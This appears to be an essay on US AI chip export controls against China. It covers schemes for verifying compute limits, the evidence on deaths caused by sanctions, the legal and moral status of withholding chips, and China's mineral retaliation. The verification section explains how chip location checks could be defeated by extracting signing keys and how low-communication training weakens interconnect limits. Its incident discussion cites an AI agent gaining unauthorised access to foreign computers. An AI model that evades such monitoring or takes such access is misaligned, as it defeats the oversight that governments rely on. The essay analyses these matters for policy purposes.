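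Beijing left about 600,000 H200 chips in Hong Kong, apparently to favour its own chip industry, so it doesn't seem to be racing at full speed to develop AI. The controls have probably sped up Chinese chipmaking more than Chinese model-building. Faster chipmaking would hardly affect an American pause of a few months in AI development, but it could undermine one that lasted into the 2030s, when Chinese factories may be making many more chips.

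VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. A longer American lead might therefore make China more willing to negotiate, but it might also make China desperate enough to put far more money into AI or to sabotage American projects. Neither prediction has been tested, because the lead has never been long enough for China to give up hope of closing it.

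### Chips as the basis of an agreement

A seven-month lead is too short to cover a slowdown of several years. Barnett concludes that almost any lasting restraint requires rivals to verify that they are all slowing down. In the scheme he considers, governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computation, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that would make the limit useless.

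Controlling the supply of chips could help enforce a limit on AI development. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars members from exporting nuclear material to countries without approved safeguards. Under the agreement, members would export large quantities of advanced AI chips only to countries that a new international agency had found to be regulating AI safely. A country that later met the standard could buy chips again.

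Belfield would introduce chip controls in stages. Governments would first give every advanced chip a unique identity and record who owns it. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start the register. Inspectors would then audit a random selection of chips, and manufacturers would add security features to new ones. Members would refuse chips to countries outside the agreement only after these steps. Belfield thinks chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment because many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, while each controlled nuclear item has between six and 59.

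The smuggling estimates show why the register matters. Belfield reports that 10²⁶ operations has become a standard threshold for giving a training run extra scrutiny. An H100 performs about 400 trillion useful operations a second in training, assuming 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent of its top speed. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, a run of that size needs

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 H100s

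Epoch AI's central estimate of the compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is more than 20 times that. The chips are spread among many buyers, but if an agreement failed to account for even a twentieth of them, a secret training run above the threshold could go undetected. When Belfield wrote, most assessments held that smuggling was small and that China was years or decades from making its own advanced chips, but both judgements now look too optimistic.

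### Checking where chips are and what they do

Inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Chips could later report their own location. A server would send the chip a coded question and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip in Frankfurt can answer a server 100 kilometres away in about one millisecond. If someone had moved the chip to Shanghai, nearly 9,000 kilometres away, the answer would take about 90 milliseconds. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem nearer. The main weakness, according to Scher and Thiergart, is that the chip signs its replies with a secret key. Anyone who extracts the key can use it to answer from another device in Frankfurt.

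Checking that a known data centre isn't training a large model is harder. In one method, the operator records every job its chips run, and inspectors rerun some of them on computers that both sides trust. If the verified jobs fill nearly all the available chip hours, there isn't enough time left for a forbidden run.

Another method is to limit the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside the group and very slow links to the outside. When several groups train a model together, they must exchange adjustments to its weights. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, that is about two terabytes per exchange, while a 1,000-word answer to a user takes a few kilobytes. The slow links would let a group answer questions but would make training across groups very slow. Barnett warns that companies keep publishing ways to train with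 much less communication, which would weaken this method.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these ideas in a "Compute Pause Button". Chips would have built-in limits on computation, or would need a renewed licence to keep running, and governments would use export controls and production quotas to keep unrestricted chips off the market. Most of this technology isn't ready. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of a tamper-resistant monitoring processor in less than two years and fit it to existing chips, but most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research.

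Any fixed limit also gets weaker as training methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 11,000 in two years at the slowest rate, and about 28 at the fastest. The fastest estimate may well be too high, but even the slowest would force governments to lower the limit repeatedly and monitor smaller and smaller data centres. Governments would also need to agree on a limit before anyone trained a catastrophically dangerous model, because a finished model can run on a few chips and no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy.

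Barnett wants controls on chipmaking tools to continue, because fewer factories are easier to monitor. He would also have small buyers rent computing power instead of owning chips, which would keep the hardware in a few large data centres. The November 2026 rule works against such monitoring in China's case. If Chinese companies lose their rented chips in Malaysia, which American officials could have arranged to monitor, they will have more reason to buy smuggled chips or Huawei's, which are much harder for outsiders to track.

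### What China would get in return

Belfield expected the agreement to begin with American allies and without China, because of general hostility, fears of Chinese espionage and Beijing's objections to the chip controls. But then the members would be slowing down while China continued, so they would either depend on their lead again or have to offer China something to join.

The obvious thing to offer China is chips. Belfield argues that his plan would be less hostile to China than the existing controls because it would at least give Beijing a way to get chips again. But that offer looks less attractive now that Beijing has kept out most of the H200s that Chinese companies could have bought.

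Chips sold to China under an agreement would stay there if the agreement collapsed. Rented computing power would be a safer reward for Washington to offer, since it could cut off access at once if China broke the rules, but Beijing would find it less valuable for the same reason.

A limit on American training might appeal to Beijing more than either. If both countries stopped at today's American level and China was eight months behind, China could catch up in about eight months. No chip sale on offer would do that. But the United States would give up the lead that the controls are meant to protect, and it would agree only if it feared uncontrolled AI more than Chinese parity. Neither Sullivan nor Bessent has taken that position.

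China would presumably also want to inspect American data centres. The START treaties are a better model for this than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under START, as Barnett notes, Washington and Moscow both limited their nuclear weapons and allowed intrusive inspections despite deep distrust. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a poor model because it allows only some countries to have nuclear weapons, and China is unlikely to accept the lower rank in AI.

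### Whether the controls destroy trust

Critics can argue that this kind of agreement is impossible while the controls last. A government that has been refused chips for four years has good reason to see an American proposal to limit AI as another way to hold it back. It may also suspect that inspectors looking for AI chips would share their findings with the people who write the export rules. If so, the controls gain a few months but prevent an agreement that could have gained years.

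The talks of autumn 2026 offer a partial test of this question. At their Washington summit in late September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said the dialogue would take place by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry confirmed the talks and the channel (Mint, *US-China AI hotline*). On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

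Six days later the United States published its rule on rented chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen the bureau issue a rule it hadn't written (quoted in Stan, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026). So Bessent's department helped write the new restriction while he was promoting the talks.

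The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The meeting was friendly despite the rule, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Bessent announced the next day that the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, gave a vaguer account, carried in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

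Chip controls therefore do not make all cooperation on AI impossible. Beijing kept talking despite a major new restriction imposed that same week. But the two leaders' agreement requires little of either country. It extends the promise that Xi and President Biden made about nuclear weapons in 2024 to other major military operations, and neither country has to give up a model, a chip or a training run. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither has said how the promise will work in practice. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) also expect the new chip curbs to strain the détente.

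McGuire thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. The controls may be one reason, but the talks can't show how much the controls matter, because Washington never proposed limits on AI development for Beijing to reject. Trump opposed slowing AI development, so he would not have proposed such limits even if the United States had sold China every chip it wanted.

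The incident channel will be a harder test of trust, because each government will have to admit when its own companies have lost control of something. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both countries would first have to make their AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other. He suggested that an obvious case would be an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in the other country. If either government reports such an incident before the other discovers it, inspections will look more realistic than they do now.

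## Whether withholding chips harms people as force does

Chip controls that gain the United States a few months are easier to defend if they hurt few people. Nobody seems to have counted the deaths or illnesses caused by a shortage of AI chips, so the closest evidence comes from much broader sanctions, which can cause deaths.

### How sanctions kill

*The impact of economic sanctions on health and health systems* (Pinna Pintor, Suhrcke and Hamelmann, 2023), a review sponsored by the World Health Organization, examined 185 sources on low- and middle-income countries. The broadest way sanctions harm health, according to the review, is by reducing income. A country that can't sell its exports earns less foreign currency, its firms lay people off, and families eat worse and put off seeing a doctor. The government also has less money and may cut spending that few people notice. One study in the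 review found that governments under sanctions spent 8 to 18 percent less on preparing for disasters.

Sanctions can also block particular supplies, such as chlorine for drinking water or spare parts for ambulances and vaccine refrigerators. Most sanctions exempt food and medicine, but a shipment of medicine still needs a bank, an insurer and a carrier, and any of them may refuse for fear of accidentally breaking a rule, which is called overcompliance. Officials also once refused to let Iraqi angina patients have nitroglycerine paste because they wrongly thought it could be used in bombs.

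A narrow restriction can kill too, if poor people depend on the trade for income. After the United States restricted minerals from mines held by armed groups in Congo, infant mortality rose near the mines, apparently because families lost their income. Cutting aid may have a similar effect. Think Global Health describes a study of 88 aid sanctions on 67 countries, in which deaths rose by an average of 3.6 percent among children under five and 6.4 percent among mothers.

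Thirty-one of the 185 sources estimated the size of an effect. Pinna Pintor and colleagues set aside four whose data may have been fraudulent, and 21 of the other 27 consistently found harm. Nearly all 27 had serious weaknesses, mainly because wars and economic crises tend to coincide with sanctions.

### The estimate of 564,000 deaths a year

Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot tried to deal with that problem in *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (*The Lancet Global Health*, 2025). They compared death rates in 152 countries from 1971 to 2021, with and without American, European or UN sanctions. They estimated that sanctions imposed by the United States or the European Union without the UN caused 564,258 deaths a year between 2012 and 2021 (95 percent confidence interval 367,838 to 760,677). By their figures, wars kill about as many people each year, including civilians.

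Sanctions of any kind were associated with death rates about 9 percent higher among children under five and 2 percent higher among people aged 60 to 80. Infant mortality was about 6 percent higher in the first three years of economic sanctions and more than 10 percent higher after the sixth year.

Governments often impose sanctions on countries that are already in trouble, so deaths might have risen anyway. The researchers used four methods to rule this out:

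- They gave more weight to unsanctioned countries that resembled the sanctioned ones.
- They checked whether deaths had begun to rise before the sanctions, and found no significant rise.
- They tested whether sanctions predicted later deaths better than deaths predicted later sanctions.
- They used votes in the UN General Assembly as a natural experiment. Washington and Brussels are more likely to punish governments that vote differently from them, and a vote in New York shouldn't itself make a baby ill.

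The last method fails if governments that vote against Washington also tend to run their economies badly. The estimates mostly held when the researchers controlled for economic policy. But with this method, the effect was clear only for young children and, under economic sanctions, for older people.

The total is much less secure than the finding that sanctions do some harm. The study treats sanctions as either on or off, so an arms embargo counts as a unilateral sanction just as a ban on oil sales does. It also reports that the extra deaths were 0.02 percent of the population of the sanctioned countries, which gives the size of that population:

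564,258 ÷ 0.0002 ≈ 2.8 billion people

Allowing for rounding, the range is 2.3 to 3.8 billion. It's hard to reach even the bottom of that range without China, which has been under American and European arms embargoes since 1989. If China is included, a large share of the 564,000 deaths are Chinese, estimated by applying an average effect to its huge population. An arms embargo is very unlikely to have killed Chinese infants on that scale.

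Other results are hard to reconcile. An earlier study by Gutmann and colleagues found that UN sanctions shortened lives by 1.2 to 1.4 years on average. Rodríguez and colleagues found no significant effect, though they can't rule out a large one. Majdzadeh (2026), in *Life expectancy is a late signal of sanctions-related harm*, cites both studies and points to Iran, where life expectancy shows no clear break when sanctions changed, even though they were among the heaviest anywhere. He doesn't conclude that Iranians were unharmed. Medicines became scarcer and more expensive, but families and the health service may have absorbed much of the damage before it showed up in national death rates.

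Arguments over individual countries have been bitter. Weisbrot and the economist Jeffrey Sachs blamed American sanctions for more than 40,000 deaths in Venezuela in 2017 and 2018. Morales and Santos (2019) disputed this in *Impact of the 2017 sanctions on Venezuela*. Santos and other colleagues later argued that most of Venezuela's economic collapse came before the sanctions and that it didn't speed up afterwards. Rodríguez (2026), in *The Role of Sanctions in Venezuela’s Collapse*, called both of these claims false and added that they would prove little anyway without accounting for oil prices. His point about oil is fair, because prices recovered after 2016 and an oil exporter should have recovered with them. But Rodríguez isn't neutral, since he directs a non-profit called Oil for Venezuela and has been an expert witness in lawsuits about the country. He disclosed both roles in the *Lancet*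 study.

Campaigners have also inflated the study's estimates into a count of tens of millions of people killed by sanctions. transnational.live's *What Mearsheimer Gets Right — and Wrong — About 38 Million Sanctions Deaths* (2026) objects that a statistical association across countries is not a count of deaths, though its author strongly opposes sanctions.

### The Iraqi child deaths

Iraq should have been the clearest case of an embargo harming civilians. The UN embargo of August 1990 covered nearly all trade, and Iraq imported about 70 percent of its food. In 1999 Unicef, the UN children's agency, surveyed 24,000 households in the centre and south of the country. Its results showed deaths among children under five rising from 56 per 1,000 births in the late 1980s to 131 in the late 1990s. Unicef's director said that half a million fewer children would have died if child mortality had kept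 falling as it did in the 1980s.

Saddam Hussein's government had supplied the interviewers for the 1999 survey. *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017) compared its results with three large surveys made after he fell, which also asked women about all the children they had given birth to. All three put child mortality for 1995 to 2000 at around 40 per 1,000 and showed only a slight rise around 1991. Dyson and Cetorelli concluded that the government had rigged the 1999 survey to get the sanctions lifted.

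A smaller survey in Baghdad in 1995, also done with government staff, had produced an estimate of 567,000 child deaths. When researchers returned with foreign supervisors, many mothers didn't confirm the deaths recorded earlier, and some of those deaths turned out to be miscarriages or stillbirths. But the correction got little attention.

The later surveys also have a weakness, since women sometimes leave out children who died. The organisers of the 2004 survey were so worried about this that they interviewed every household again, and the rate still came out low. If the true rate was 131, mothers in three separate surveys would have had to leave out more than two-thirds of the children they had lost. Dyson and Cetorelli's explanation is much more likely.

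In *The boundless attempts to conceal and justify the brutal Sanctions Regime*, the Geneva human rights group GICJ rejects their conclusion and recalls that Iraqis were holding funerals for children almost daily. Such frequent funerals are compatible with either figure. Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, told an inquiry in 2010 that a rate of 130 per 1,000 had meant about 90,000 deaths a year, which implies some 690,000 births. At 40 per 1,000, about 76 young children would still have died every day. Blair used the false figure of 130 to argue that removing Saddam had saved children's lives, so both opponents of the sanctions and supporters of the invasion relied on it.

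The sanctions may still have killed many children. According to MERIP's *The Public Health Impact of Sanctions* (2000), Iraq's output per person fell from around $3,500 to under $700. Child mortality kept falling in neighbouring countries while Iraq made little progress, and when a decline stalls, more children die than if it had continued, even if the rate never rises. Dyson and Cetorelli call the sanctions a very small part of what Saddam brought on Iraq. The surveys alone can't establish that, because they don't separate the effects of the embargo from those of bad government or the bombing of power and water plants.

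### What a chip shortage does to people

MERIP's list of what makes an embargo deadly is a useful first test for chip controls. The worst embargoes cover all goods, have many countries' support, start quickly, hit a country that depends heavily on imports, and come on top of other disasters. The chip controls have some allied support, and China depends on foreign suppliers for the best chips. But the controls cover only one class of goods, which doesn't include food or drink.

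The people most directly affected work for firms that need chips. Some in China's chip industry lost their jobs after the first controls, and developers such as Moonshot expect long delays to their next models. Prices give a rough measure of the cost to buyers. At the tripled mainland price of October 2026, a buyer paid about 4 million yuan ($600,000) extra for a server with eight H200s. But Beijing caused much of the shortage behind that price by keeping most H200s off the mainland. Washington still forbids the sale of Blackwell servers to China, so the difference between their prices in Shanghai and Singapore would give a better estimate of what the American ban costs a Chinese buyer.

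University researchers probably suffer more than big companies, which can pay grey-market prices or rent thousands of chips abroad. Most academic projects need far fewer than the 758 H100s at which the November 2026 rule begins to apply, so a Chinese university can still legally rent what it needs in Malaysia, but data centres may refuse it anyway. *Scholasticide and Population Health in the Eastern Mediterranean* describes publishers, banks and software platforms that shut out academics in sanctioned countries even where the law didn't require it. The November rule could have the same effect, because it presumes the worst about a data centre that can't identify its customers, and the easiest way for a small operator to be safe is to turn away all Chinese customers.

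Patients could lose the most in the long run, though most medical AI in use today needs little computing power. A program that looks for tumours in a scan can run on a single chip well below the American limits. Later systems might save many more lives and need many more chips. Suppose AI eventually prevented 1 percent of China's roughly 11 million deaths a year, and the controls delayed this by six weeks to four months, which is about the effect they may have had on Chinese models:

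110,000 × 6/52 ≈ 13,000 deaths

110,000 × 4/12 ≈ 37,000 deaths

The 1 percent figure is invented, and hospitals may adopt new tools so slowly that a few months' delay to the model makes no difference. But the calculation shows that a mild control on a very useful technology could lead to as many deaths as a small war. These deaths would be hard to identify, because the people would have died of ordinary diseases that nobody could yet treat.

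Some of the harm falls on other countries. Telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, quoted in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, expects the November rule to make digital development in South-East Asia more expensive. People in India or Kenya who use cheap open models from China would also wait longer for the next ones.

Majdzadeh's advice for ordinary sanctions applies well to chip controls. Researchers who wait for a change in life expectancy will be too late, so he would track shortages, delayed purchases, refusals by nervous suppliers and interrupted treatment. For chips, researchers could record how long hospitals and laboratories wait for computing time, and which medical projects they drop. They could then compare projects that need a lot of computing with similar projects that need little, before and after October 2022. A fair account would also count any harm the controls prevented, such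 as surveillance or weapons work that Chinese agencies couldn't carry out.

### What the law counts as force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force against another country. When governments drafted it in 1945, Brazil proposed also banning the threat or use of economic measures, but the drafting committee rejected the proposal (Pobjie 2024, *Elements of ‘Use of Force’*). Many developing and newly independent countries reopened the question in the 1960s, arguing that economic pressure could threaten a state's independence as surely as an army could, but they never won general agreement. Pobjie concludes that the ban covers only physical force.

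International law treats a blockade as force. In 1974 the UN General Assembly listed blockading another country's ports with armed forces as an act of aggression. So a navy that stops grain ships is using force, but a government that forbids its farmers to sell the same grain abroad isn't, even if both cause the same hunger.

Economic pressure can still break a different rule, the ban on intervening in another state's affairs. In 1970 the General Assembly declared that no state may use economic measures to coerce another into giving up its sovereign rights. The International Court of Justice applied this rule in *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), a case Nicaragua brought against the United States. The United States had stopped its aid to Nicaragua, cut the country's sugar quota by 90 percent and then banned all trade with it. The court said it couldn't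 regard these measures as a breach of the customary rule against intervention. A state doesn't have to go on trading with another unless it has promised to.

The United States had made such a promise in a 1956 treaty of friendship with Nicaragua, and the court found that the embargo broke it. The court also held, by 12 votes to three, that American attacks on Nicaraguan ports and patrol boats violated the ban on the use of force.

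On that reasoning, the chip controls aren't force, and probably aren't unlawful intervention either. China's best treaty argument would rest on World Trade Organization rules. But those rules let members take certain measures they consider necessary for their essential security, and the US government says the controls qualify.

Beijing objects to more than a refusal to sell. According to Global Times, its Foreign Ministry called the November rule "a typical act of economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and accused Washington of interfering in China's trade with other countries. The charge of coercion is the weaker one. In the court's view, unlawful intervention means forcing a state to decide a certain way on a matter it has a right to decide freely, and the controls don't require Beijing to decide anything. If Washington offered to lift them in return for, say, a change in China's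 military policy, the legal charge would be stronger, even though China would then have a way to end the harm.

The complaint about long-arm jurisdiction is more serious. The Nicaragua judgment supports America's freedom to stop trading with China, but it doesn't obviously support America's claim to decide what a Malaysian data centre may rent to a Chinese company. Even allied European governments made much the same complaint about the American pipeline sanctions in 1982.

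### Gordon, Pattison and Fabre

The law draws its line at physical force, but several philosophers think that people's suffering matters more than the method.

Joy Gordon made the best-known case against sanctions in her 1999 article *A Peaceful, Silent, Deadly Remedy*, written while Iraq was under embargo. She compared broad sanctions to a siege, in which the poor, the sick and the very young run short first while the ruler and his army keep what they need. An army that deliberately starved civilians this way would break just war theory's rule against targeting them. Gordon also objected that sanctions use ordinary people's suffering to pressure their government, and that they rarely work well enough to justify it.

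Gordon's first objection mostly doesn't apply to chip controls, because chips aren't necessities. Her second objection is also weaker here. If the aim is denial, the controls work when a laboratory lacks chips, and they don't require any Chinese family to become poorer, as broad sanctions often do. The second objection would return if Washington meant to hold back China's whole economy, as Beijing suspects.

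James Pattison, who wrote *The Alternatives to War* (2018), is more willing to accept sanctions. He thinks they should be compared with a government's other options, including going to war or standing by while an atrocity continues. A sanction that harms some innocent people may be the least bad choice. This is a strong argument for sanctioning a country that has just invaded its neighbour. It is a much weaker argument for the chip controls, because the United States wasn't choosing between controls and war in 2022. The likely alternative was to keep selling chips, so the controls have to be better than that.

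In *Economic Statecraft* (2018), Cécile Fabre starts from people's right to trade across borders, but she doesn't think it protects trade that helps someone violate other people's human rights. A government may therefore stop its firms from supplying the violator. This would justify refusing chips to a Chinese agency that uses them to track a persecuted minority, but it's harder to justify refusing them to a company designing cancer drugs. The usual answer is that nobody can be sure where a chip will end up, which is plausible given smuggling. It's less convincing for rented chips, since a data centre operator can cut off a customer who breaks the terms. An exception for medical research would be easier to defend morally than the November rule's exception for recommendation systems.

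### Harm or a benefit withheld

Defenders can say that the controls don't harm China at all. Nvidia's chips belong to Nvidia, and a person who declines to sell you something hasn't injured you. Critics reply that Chinese companies are plainly worse off than they would have been without the controls. The two sides disagree about the baseline, the situation we compare with the present to decide whether someone has lost anything.

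| Baseline | Are Chinese users worse off? |
|---|---|
| What they had before October 2022 | No, they have much more computing power now |
| What they would have had without the controls | Yes, by some unknown amount |
| What they had a right to | Depends on whether anyone has a right to buy chips |

Unicef's estimate of half a million child deaths also depended on the choice of baseline. The agency compared Iraq with a future in which child mortality had kept falling, rather than with the Iraq of 1990. The second baseline in the table is the right one for measuring effects, and the estimate of delayed medical benefits above uses it. But it can't show who has wronged whom, since a shop that closes early also leaves its customers worse off than if it had stayed open, without wronging them.

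Withholding chips can mean different things, depending on who refuses the sale. Nvidia stopped shipping AI chips to China in November 2026, and if that was its own decision, it was withholding its own goods. When Washington refuses a licence, it blocks a sale between a willing seller and a willing buyer, although the seller is at least an American company under American law. When Washington tells TSMC not to make a chip for a Chinese designer, both companies are foreign, so the United States is no longer just declining to sell.

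Reliance also matters. Moonshot trains its models on rented foreign chips, and closing that access takes away something the company was using. Giving 90 days' notice makes this less harsh, but it still isn't the same as refusing a new sale. Need matters most. If you own the only well in a desert, refusing to sell water to a thirsty traveller is very close to killing him, even though the well is yours. So a refusal to sell comes closer to inflicting harm when the buyer needs the goods to live, can't get them elsewhere, already depends on them, or would have bought them from someone else. For now, buyers can't get advanced chips elsewhere, and in some cases they already depend on them or would have bought them from someone else, but they don't need them to live.

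### Four ways of cutting people off

| Case | Severity | Who suffers first | Can it be undone? | Does compliance end it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food blockade of Germany, 1914–19 | Hundreds of thousands of deaths | Children, the old and the sick | No | Only after a long delay |
| Arab oil embargo, 1973–74 | Recession and high prices | Drivers, workers and poor oil importers | Mostly | Partial compliance was enough |
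| Chip controls on China | Higher costs and later models | AI companies and researchers | Mostly, apart from lost time | No, there is no general demand |
| Cutting off an AI model, 2026 | Depends on how much users rely on it | Businesses and governments using it | Quickly | Users have nothing to comply with |

The British blockade of Germany was force by any definition. In 1918 the German government put civilian deaths from it at 763,000. A study ten years later put them at about 424,000, so here too the first number was probably too high. The Allies kept the blockade in place after Germany stopped fighting in November 1918. They began to let food through the following March and lifted the blockade in July, once Germany had ratified the peace treaty.

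In October 1973, Arab oil producers stopped selling oil to the United States and a few other countries because they supported Israel. Oil is sold on a world market, so prices roughly quadrupled for everybody, including poor countries that had no part in the dispute. The producers lifted the embargo on the United States the following March, after talks had produced only part of the Israeli withdrawal they had demanded. Some American lawyers argued at the time that the embargo violated the UN Charter, an argument that would be awkward for Washington today. Brosche observed that economic warfare "is a game that all can play" in *The Arab Oil Embargo and United States Pressure Against Chile*, which considered the embargo together with American economic pressure on Chile's left-wing government.

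A chip ban does far less immediate damage than either, because the chips a country already has keep working. But while a German government could surrender and a Western one could press Israel, Beijing has no stated way to get the controls lifted. That makes the controls look morally less like blackmail and more like permanent exclusion, which isn't obviously kinder.

Cutting off a model takes effect much faster than withholding chips. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how, in June 2026, Washington required licences before foreigners could use Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Companies and government offices in allied countries lost a tool they were already using, without warning and with no remedy in their contracts. Judged by whether people already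 relied on what they lost, this was a clearer harm than refusing to sell someone a new chip.

The harm wasn't very deep, because users could turn to other models. Woodward and Rogoyski think the danger lies mostly in the future, since most successful break-ins still exploit basic security failings that can be fixed without a frontier model. The harm would be much worse if hospitals or electricity companies came to depend on a single model to find and repair flaws in their software and then lost access to it, while attackers kept using models that nobody could switch off.

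### "An Act of War"

In July 2023 *The New York Times Magazine* published Alex Palmer's article on the October 2022 rules, *"An Act of War": Inside America's Silicon Blockade Against China*. The quoted phrase came from C. J. Muse, a semiconductor analyst at the investment bank Evercore ISI. He told Palmer that if someone had described the rules to him five years earlier, he would have assumed the two countries were at war.

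Muse knew the industry, so he was well placed to describe how extraordinary the rules seemed from within it. The United States had spent decades encouraging trade with China, and the rules even stopped Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. But countries have long used such rules in peacetime, including through CoCom, which controlled exports to the Soviet bloc for 45 years.

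Chip export controls are not legally an "act of war" or a "blockade", since no warship has stopped a cargo of chips. War is also a poor description of the harm so far. The price of a server in China has tripled, some companies will release their models late, and a few researchers have turned to smugglers. Chen Hong of East China Normal University told Global Times that the United States "can raise costs but not cap China's growth." If he is right, the controls do far less harm than even a small war.

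The claim would be harder to dismiss if the United States began switching off chips that China already had. Suppose a Chinese power grid ran on chips that needed a renewable licence, the United States refused to renew it, and hospitals lost power. Pobjie argues that an act with physical effects can count as force even without a physical weapon. On that view, China would have a serious case that this was an attack.

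## How chip controls provoke retaliation

China makes no advanced chips that the United States needs, so it has answered American chip controls mostly by withholding minerals. Its strongest position is in rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets, lasers and electronics. China does more than 90 percent of the world's rare-earth refining, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Two of these metals, dysprosium and terbium, go into the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles.

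### How a network becomes a weapon

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains how governments come to have this kind of power. Newcomers to global networks of trade and finance usually connect to whoever already has the most connections. A bank joins the payment system that its partners use, and a chip designer goes to the foundry that already has the best machines. Eventually most business passes through a few hubs, although many people had expected these networks to spread power around because anyone could join them.

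A government with authority over a hub can use it to watch what passes through or to shut someone out. Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials searched its records for terrorists' money. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks.

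To do this, a government needs both a hub on its territory and the laws and officials to tell the companies there what to do. The United States has had both for decades. China had the mines and refineries but only a patchy system for controlling exports until it passed a general export control law in 2020. Detailed rules on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, took effect on 1 December 2024. Two days later, Beijing used its new powers to ban mineral sales to the United States.

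When one country cuts off a critical good, it invites the other to do the same, for two reasons. The country that loses access learns that its dependence is dangerous, and it looks for goods on which the other side depends just as much. It also has less to lose from a quarrel. While Washington still sold China its best chips, its threat to stop gave Beijing a reason to keep exporting minerals. Washington could no longer make that threat once it had ended the sales.

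### The exchanges since 2022

| Trigger | Chinese response | Days | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip rules, 7 October 2022 | Complaint to the World Trade Organization, 12 December 2022 | 66 | Legal action only |
| The same rules | Ban on Micron's chips in critical infrastructure, 21 May 2023 | 226 | One US company |
| Dutch limits on chipmaking machines, 30 June 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium, 3 July 2023 | 3 | Exports to all countries |
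| Tighter US chip rules, 17 October 2023 | Licences for graphite, 20 October 2023 | 3 | Exports to all countries |
| US rules on memory and chipmaking tools, 2 December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, 3 December 2024 | 1 | Exports to the US |
| US tariff of 10 percent, 1 February 2025 | Licences for tungsten and four other metals, 4 February 2025 | 3 | Exports to all countries |
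| US "reciprocal" tariffs, 2 April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths, 4 April 2025 | 2 | Exports to all countries |
| US affiliates rule, 29 September 2025 | Controls on more rare earths, batteries and foreign-made goods, 9 October 2025 | 10 | Worldwide |
| Dutch takeover of decisions at Nexperia, 30 September 2025 | Ban on exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, 4 October 2025 | 4 | One company and its customers |
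| Pentagon list of Chinese firms with military links, 2026 | Ten US firms cut off from dual-use goods, 46 barred from government contracts, 22 June 2026 | Unclear | Named US firms |
| US ban on new Chinese robots and other measures, July 2026 | Drone export controls and four other measures, 5 August 2026 | At most 35 | Mostly the US |
| US remote-access rule, 16 November 2026 | Threat of countermeasures, 17 November 2026 | 1 | None by 2 December |

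The link between China's action against Micron and its trigger is weaker than in most of the other cases. Beijing cited cybersecurity, and it opened its review of the company on the day Japan announced its own limits on chipmaking tools. Micron was also a convenient target because Chinese buyers could get the same kinds of memory from South Korea.

Beijing has also used its regulators. It opened an antitrust investigation into Nvidia a week after the December 2024 rule. In September 2025 it began an investigation into cheap imports of American analogue chips, one day after Washington blacklisted 23 Chinese entities.

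Five of the responses above were trade restrictions that followed controls on chips or chipmaking tools. The two from early 2025 were responses to tariffs. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) makes the same distinction, linking the December 2024 ban to chip rules and the April 2025 rare-earth licences to President Trump's tariffs. The measures of June and August 2026 were responses to neither chip controls nor tariffs. Seth (2026), in *US-China rare earth clash 2.0*, reported that the June measures were retaliation for the Pentagon's list. In August, Beijing complained about the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecoms, and the Department of Homeland Security.

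China's responses did very different amounts of damage. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium would reduce American output by $3.4 billion, or about a hundredth of 1 percent. Buyers also found ways around the ban, which covered antimony too. Reuters found that American imports of antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico in the five months after the ban took effect nearly matched the total for the previous three years. China, like the United States, evidently has trouble stopping restricted goods from being shipped through third countries.

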